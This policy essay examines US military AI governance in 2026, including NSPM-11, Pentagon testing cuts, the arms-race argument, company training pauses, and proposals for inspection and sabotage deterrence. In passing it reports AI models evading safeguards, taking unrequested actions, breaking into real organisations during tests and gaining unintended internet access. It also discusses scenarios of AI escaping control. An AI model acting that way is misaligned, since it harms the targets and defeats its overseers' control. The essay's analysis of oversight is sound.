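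In April 2026 the military also approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine for how commanders choose targets. Previously a person started each action, but the new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it. Its drafters wrote that faster warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. They also warned of serious moral and legal dilemmas and called for clear ethical guidelines, but did not supply any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because its passage on full autonomy is about the future.

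### What NSPM-11 replaced and what it added

In NSPM-11, Trump cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. The Biden framework banned some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set the minimum steps agencies had to take to manage the risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the new memorandum has no such framework. EPIC also notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump promised to respect the privacy and liberties of American citizens, although the Constitution also protects non-citizens in the United States.

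But NSPM-11 contains more safety work than its critics' descriptions suggest. National security agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must prioritise research on all four qualities. The White House also set deadlines for several tasks:

| Task | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | 3 September |
| Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September |
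| Plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI | 3 September |
| Submit common methods for testing AI | 3 October |
| Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks | 3 October |

Common testing methods would help because at present one agency may have to repeat another's tests if it can't tell what they measured. The agencies first submit the methods to two White House officials, and some of the methods may stay secret. The test range depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum also covers hiring and suppliers.

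Two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, viewed the memo more favourably than EPIC did. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the White House treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Under Biden, a civilian standards agency tested frontier models with the companies' consent. Trump's approach moves testing into the security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Nguyen warns that a standard is only as useful as the means of checking compliance, and wants Congress to write the main rules into law and fund independent evaluation.

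Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change between the two presidents' policies, which both made human commanders responsible for the AI they use. He questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out such a policy, since it has shown little respect for limits on its power.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from caution to speed. It notes that Trump kept the language on human accountability but dropped requirements for several layers of review before deployment. His bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance are clear, but no office has the specific job of enforcing them. By contrast, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the memorandum and the executive order of 2 June as a move towards caution, after a year in which the administration had let AI companies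 operate fairly freely.

These judgements differ partly because they compare NSPM-11 with different policies. It is stricter than the January strategy but has fewer specific safeguards than the Biden framework. The qualities Trump demands are sensible, but the arrangements for checking them are weak. The Pentagon would have to do much of the new testing, and it had just cut the office with the most experience of judging weapons independently.

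### The missing update to Directive 3000.09

At the Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked if the Pentagon had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping pace with the growth of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, did not confirm that it had, but said Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" because of lessons from the war with Iran and what an adversary could now do.

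Michael gave two examples, The Cipher Brief reported. The United States wants machines that can search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz by themselves, and an interceptor in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. A person would have almost no time to approve the interceptor's shot, and a mistaken attack on a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew would usually do more harm than a mistake in the mine search. Michael therefore wanted rules that distinguish between levels of risk, and expected to revise them more often.

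That is a good argument for changing the directive, but not necessarily for loosening it. The Pentagon could ease the review of mine-hunting drones and tighten the rules for targeting software. Just Security published a proposal to revise the directive modestly and tighten its definitions, because officials and critics use "autonomous weapon" to mean different things. An article in Small Wars Journal suggested that the Pentagon might relax its standards for lower-risk systems and keep a person in control of lethal ones.

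Trump's deadline passed without a published update. The Pentagon had still not released one in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, and none seems to have appeared by early December. Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether the new rules will be looser. At United Nations talks in September on a framework for autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. This suggests that Washington doesn't want such a rule internationally, but it could still keep one for its own forces.

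Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more such weapons. The team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command must consult Congress on new powers by 31 December and choose a commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. None of the milestones she lists concerns testing.

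The team has promised that competitions, exercises and combat will decide which systems the forces buy in large numbers. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Trials with troops can expose weaknesses that a laboratory would miss, but they are less likely to reveal rare faults, which a company competing for a large order has little reason to look for.

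### Where the Pentagon still requires checks

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved rules for AI-assisted software development on 31 August 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. The code must be reviewed and tested about as rigorously as code that people write, and teams must record which models they used. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Davies wanted the speed AI offers but held developers fully responsible for the result.

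Some faster procedures may also do little harm. In September Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. The services may no longer repeat a safety review for the same system and use, unless a significant change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. Commanders must weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The case for moving faster is strong when drones are attacking a base. Officials may also give temporary approval when tests indicate a low or "manageable" risk. This is riskier, because people under pressure may call almost any risk manageable.

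### The Senate bill on commercial models

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill aimed at helping the Pentagon learn more about the AI models it buys. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill's main requirements.

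A company would have to tell the Pentagon about its security measures, who has access to its models, any theft or sabotage, and any case in which a model evaded safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. The company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour. The defence secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the detailed regulations.

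The bill would help the Pentagon learn about incidents like those in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into real organisations during tests. But it relies mainly on companies to report problems honestly, and a company may fear losing its contract if it admits that its model misbehaves. Independent tests by the Pentagon would help check those reports.

Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks argued that adversaries were trying to steal American technology and that the Pentagon had to be able to stop them. So fear of a rival can also win support for oversight, at least when a measure protects secrets as well as safety.

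### What is known of China's rules

China has no publicly known counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and nobody publishes audits of the PLA like those GAO publishes on the Pentagon. At United Nations talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody could stop once they had started, which would exclude almost any weapon an army would want. China has since said that weapons should stay under human control, including in a 2024 pledge with the United States on nuclear weapons.

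Little is known about how the PLA tests its AI. The short deadlines in many of its requests to companies would leave little time to develop and thoroughly test a weapon, but the PLA may do its own testing later. Its leaders distrust their officers' judgement, so they could rely more on machines or insist on approving important decisions themselves.

In NSPM-11, Trump accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He gave no evidence, and Chinese secrecy makes the claim hard to check. Chinese planners who read Hegseth's January strategy could easily make the same accusation against the United States. Each side then has reason to think the other would not match its caution. Security experts from both countries have called for agreed limits on military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand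 AI and drone capabilities*.

### Whether the race caused the changes

The cuts to the test office probably had domestic causes. Hegseth justified them by citing waste and bureaucracy, and he made them while the administration was cutting staff across the government. The Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump created to cut federal spending, took part in the internal review. Hegseth also mentioned getting weapons to troops quickly, but an administration that disliked bureaucracy could want that even without a foreign rival.

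By January 2026 the office had regained nine of its ten cyber posts and nine of 14 in space and strategic warfare, but only five of 19 in land warfare. Cyber and space are two of the fields in which China worries the Pentagon most. The reasons for this pattern aren't public, but it also fits poorly with the idea that officials sacrificed testing to race China, because a government that saw testing only as an obstacle would be unlikely to restore those posts first.

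The Pentagon's neglect of responsible AI began before Trump returned to office. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. A lack of staff also contributed, and the rush to adopt new models may have too.

Rivalry explains more of the January strategy, the targeting doctrine and the planned update to Directive 3000.09. Hegseth and Michael both gave foreign competition as a reason for moving faster or allowing more autonomy, and the doctrine gives the same reason. There were other reasons too. Michael cited the war with Iran, and the military says its doctrine came from a review lasting several years. Soon after taking office in January 2025, a year before the strategy, Trump ordered officials to end Biden's rules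 on advanced AI. Even then he presented deregulation as a way to maintain American dominance in AI, so his wish to deregulate is hard to separate from rivalry.

The administration would probably have cut the test office and replaced Biden's memorandum even without a Chinese rival. But it would have found it much harder to argue that delay was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, because that argument depends on a rival getting ahead. No public evidence yet shows that an AI weapon reached troops with a fault the old procedures would have caught. The cuts make such evidence less likely to appear, since fewer people are looking for faults and the office's annual reports are no longer on its website.

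## Whether one country can slow down while its rivals continue

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, and he assumed that America's rivals would not slow down. Many people who worry about AI accidents assume the same. If they are right, a country that slows down alone may become weaker without becoming safer.

### The argument for carrying on

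An AI system that escaped its makers' control, or helped someone create a new disease, could harm people everywhere, whichever country had built it. If China is going to build such a system anyway, American restraint won't prevent the disaster. It would leave American networks facing better Chinese cyber tools, and Washington would have less to bargain with in any talks on limits. Restraint could also add to the danger if the country that slowed down was the more careful of the two. Tan uses similar reasoning in a numerical model of two states racing to deploy AGI, in which the harm from a disaster cancels out.

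The argument against slowing down alone assumes that the rival would keep up its speed if the leading country slowed, and that most of the danger comes from the rival's AI rather than the country's own. The evidence doesn't fully support either assumption.

AI executives as well as officials have made this argument. Abiri quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban never became law. Its supporters said the United States would lose the race to China without it.

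In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The Pentagon did not support the call, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States must not lose this race, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Politico. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that a runaway AI was as dangerous to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. He was talking about accidents with America's own AI, which getting ahead of China does not make less likely.

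### The Super Intelligence Force and the company accord

President Trump now calls AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same. He uses the phrase for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people.

On the same day, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator would assess them, and an independent board committee would oversee the whole arrangement.

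Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting without signing. If all six signatories adopt the same checks at once, none loses ground to the others. But a company that skimps on the checks faces no penalty, no Chinese company takes part, and none of the checks limits how quickly a model's abilities may grow.

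On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials meant to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence since August, heads the group. Its other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

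Clayton made the case for racing when he said that "the risk of not being first is high." He said falling behind would increase the dangers from adversaries, while being first would help the United States deal with them (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Like Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for using part of a lead to work on safety, this argument works only if the leader does use its lead that way. But in June Trump shortened a planned safety review, partly to protect the lead.

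Kupor said on 12 October that there was "no magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing if America slowed down. But he also said the government would not simply take companies' word that their products were safe, and discussed outside security audits whose results officials could verify, according to MeriTalk. So even Kupor's version of the race argument, which rules out a general slowdown, leaves room for a good deal of oversight.

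### The case against sacrificing safety rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri calls the policy of giving up safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it fails even for a government that cares only about national security. Abiri rejects the three claims the policy depends on: that the extra speed would produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation, and that the country would end up more secure overall.

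The claim about a lasting lead is the easiest to dispute. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. The delay in months is a better guide, because scores are hard to translate into military advantage. Epoch AI puts China's average delay at about seven months. Even in that short time, defenders could use a new model to repair a lot of software. Some supporters of racing also expect AI to begin improving itself so fast that a small lead becomes decisive. Past cases of rivals catching up can't show whether this will happen, because people still did most of the research then.

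Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow companies down. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and one review found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But those standards rewarded companies for making a different product, whereas a safety review usually delays the product a company already planned to release.

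Anthropic's experience suggests that such delays do set a company back against its competitors. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic also warned investors in a filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Both statements appear in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article highly critical of the company. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence, but Amodei's estimate is harder to dismiss. Other rules, such as reporting incidents or admitting auditors, take much less time because a company can follow them without postponing a release.

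On security, Abiri argues that deregulation leads first to cyberattacks and mass disinformation, later to easier access to biological weapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. American rules could not prevent all of this, because anyone can download Chinese open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The rules would mostly delay the dangers from cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and a few months may be too short to prepare for a new disease.

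Abiri's case is strongest on accidents, although calling uncontrollable AGI a guaranteed result of deregulation is an exaggeration. The models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 belonged to American developers. Better rules on testing could have prevented some of those incidents whatever China was doing.

People who use the race argument also tend to overlook China's rules. In 2023 Beijing required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments. It dropped a plan to license every such service in advance, which Abiri sees as a Chinese version of the same sacrifice. The remaining rules mostly concern political content, so they may do little to keep a model under control, but they show that Beijing will accept some delay to its companies to protect something it cares about.

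### What Chinese companies would do

If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow down too, because they depend on American progress. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the original price. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind American companies instead of six or seven.

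The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of 13 months if past trends hold. Distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power and distillation still closed the gap by six and a half months, their lead would fall to about three and a quarter months. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would disappear. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. But a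 fixed cap would shrink the lead more each year than a proportional cut would, because China would keep adding chips while American computing power stayed the same.

American companies could also keep building at full speed but hold each model back for six months of testing. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the American lead might stay the same or even grow. The delay would do less to reduce the danger, because a spy could still steal an unreleased model and the company's own staff would go on using it to develop the next one.

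It isn't clear how long China's dependence will last. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. The defences also hide a model's reasoning better than its actions, so a Chinese company can still learn from the code an American model writes. Coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research and breaking into networks, and the one in which China seems to have copied most and come closest to the American frontier.

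The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that China would carry on at full speed, but it supports a US slowdown of only months, not years.

### What the companies did

From 2023 Anthropic's safety policy required it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, cited the change in November when it organised a statement against Anthropic. Anthropic later pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

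On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for its rivals. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in full.

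Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also put sensitive models on isolated computers, but smaller research projects continued. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

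The six-week delay will probably have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, whose median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. About 94 per cent of the delay is lost because research continues in the meantime.

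Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every American frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

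| Waiting period | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. All the figures are very uncertain, and because they come from versions of one model of AI progress, their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the figures are roughly right, none of these measures would gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

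OpenAI stopped more completely but for a shorter time. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A company can therefore stop its own work almost at once, but Kupor argued that there is no similar way to stop a rival's.

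These pauses show that leading companies have some room to slow down, as two of them stopped important work without waiting for their competitors. Investors did not punish Anthropic, whose shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. But both companies also had selfish reasons to pause, since a stolen or escaped model would hurt its maker, and neither has accepted a delay long enough to lose its place among the leading developers.

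Outsiders also cannot check everything the companies say. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training begins. But the company told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. False statements in such a filing carry legal penalties, so the delay is probably real.

One company's caution can spread to others through hiring. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those employers then take more interest in the same practices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic's participation also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. It works among companies that compete for the same people, but the US and Chinese governments don't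 recruit from the same pool.

### Ways to slow down together

If making superintelligence safe takes many years, as Lifland believes, a lead of several months won't give any country enough time, and governments will need an agreement. In July the AI Futures Project proposed that countries delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause first, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without falling behind.

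The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit, the November 2024 pledge by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. They gave up little, because neither government wanted to hand those decisions to AI, and the pledge came with no inspections. Other countries may find it harder to keep. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a system for partly automating nuclear retaliation, and that a weaker state losing ground might want something similar.

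Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, but on 29 September Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. This makes a broad agreement unlikely while Trump is in office, although presidents have changed their minds about arms control before. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later he signed a treaty with it that abolished a class of missiles.

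Britain is seeking an agreement among a larger group of countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so both would be at the talks. But the group works by consensus and can't enforce its decisions, and Burnham has not proposed a limit on the models themselves. Disclosure of incidents may be the most useful part, because a government that learned of a rival's accidents would have less reason to suspect an attack.

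On the same day as Burnham's speech, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already accepted that the world might one day need to slow AI development, in its response to an open letter from employees of AI companies (discussed in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

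OpenAI suggests measuring models by their perplexity, a simple, single-number measure of how well they predict text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful actions) to make the model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity. An agreed limit would have to cover what models can do as well as how well they predict text.

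### What inspectors could see

Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment, which makes it easier to monitor than most software development. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register the chips and trace where they go. Satellites can photograph a large data centre while it is under construction, and inspectors could estimate its capacity from the images, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site at Horinger.

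Inspectors could use the number of chips at a site to work out the most computation it could put into training in a given time. Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the site could carry out about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁷ operations, Horinger would need about a year to reach the limit. Inspectors who visited every few months would have several chances to catch a violation.

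Inspectors couldn't tell from power use alone whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. They would also need to see how the chips were connected and records of what the chips ran. Companies would resist this to protect their trade secrets, and armed forces would resist even more strongly. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have almost the same access to American AI companies as employees do. It is hard to imagine Washington giving Chinese inspectors that kind of access, or Beijing giving it to Americans.

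Better methods would also weaken any limit on computing power. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given result each year, after three years a training run within the limit could achieve what once took eight times as much computing. Inspectors can't detect new ideas, and they would also miss a stolen model, since a spy can carry one away on a few storage devices and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Most of the military AI now in use, such as software that guides a drone to its target, needs too little computing power for inspectors to notice.

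Inspection could probably support a limit on the largest training runs, but not a ban on military AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements, though each side would have to trust the monitoring system.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", could deter states from seeking a permanent advantage in AI, even without a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt, perhaps starting with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then bombing data centres or power stations if those failed. The threat already exists, they think, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. To make it less likely to cause a war, they want governments to make clear what would provoke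 an attack, build data centres away from cities and be more open about what happens inside them.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under this proposal, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, when nobody may know how close the rival is. The threat is useless if the state waits too long, but if it acts too early, it attacks an ordinary commercial data centre, perhaps one that also serves banks and hospitals, in a country with nuclear weapons. Supporters can rightly reply that nuclear deterrence has also survived vague red lines, and that a state doesn't need to be certain of an attack to fear one, but vague red lines were safer when the forbidden act was an invasion or a missile launch.

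Sabotage may also achieve little. The victim could rebuild, spread its work over more sites or train in secret, and destroying chips does not destroy the knowledge of how to build the model. Rendall and colleagues warn that covert attacks could be dangerous because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win. A nervous government might also blame an enemy for a training run that failed by accident.

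The proposal also conflicts with the effort to protect models from theft. Deterrence requires each country's AI projects to stay vulnerable, while American agencies are helping companies secure theirs. Anthropic alone has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Each repair makes it harder for China to steal a model, but also harder to stop one by cyberattack, which leaves bombing as the more reliable option.

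Whether states would take such risks depends on how much they think they would lose by coming second. If superintelligence could find every submarine and shoot down every missile, a country without it could no longer deter a nuclear attack and might strike in desperation. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. If he is right, a country that fell behind would keep its nuclear deterrent and have less reason to race or to attack a rival's data centres.
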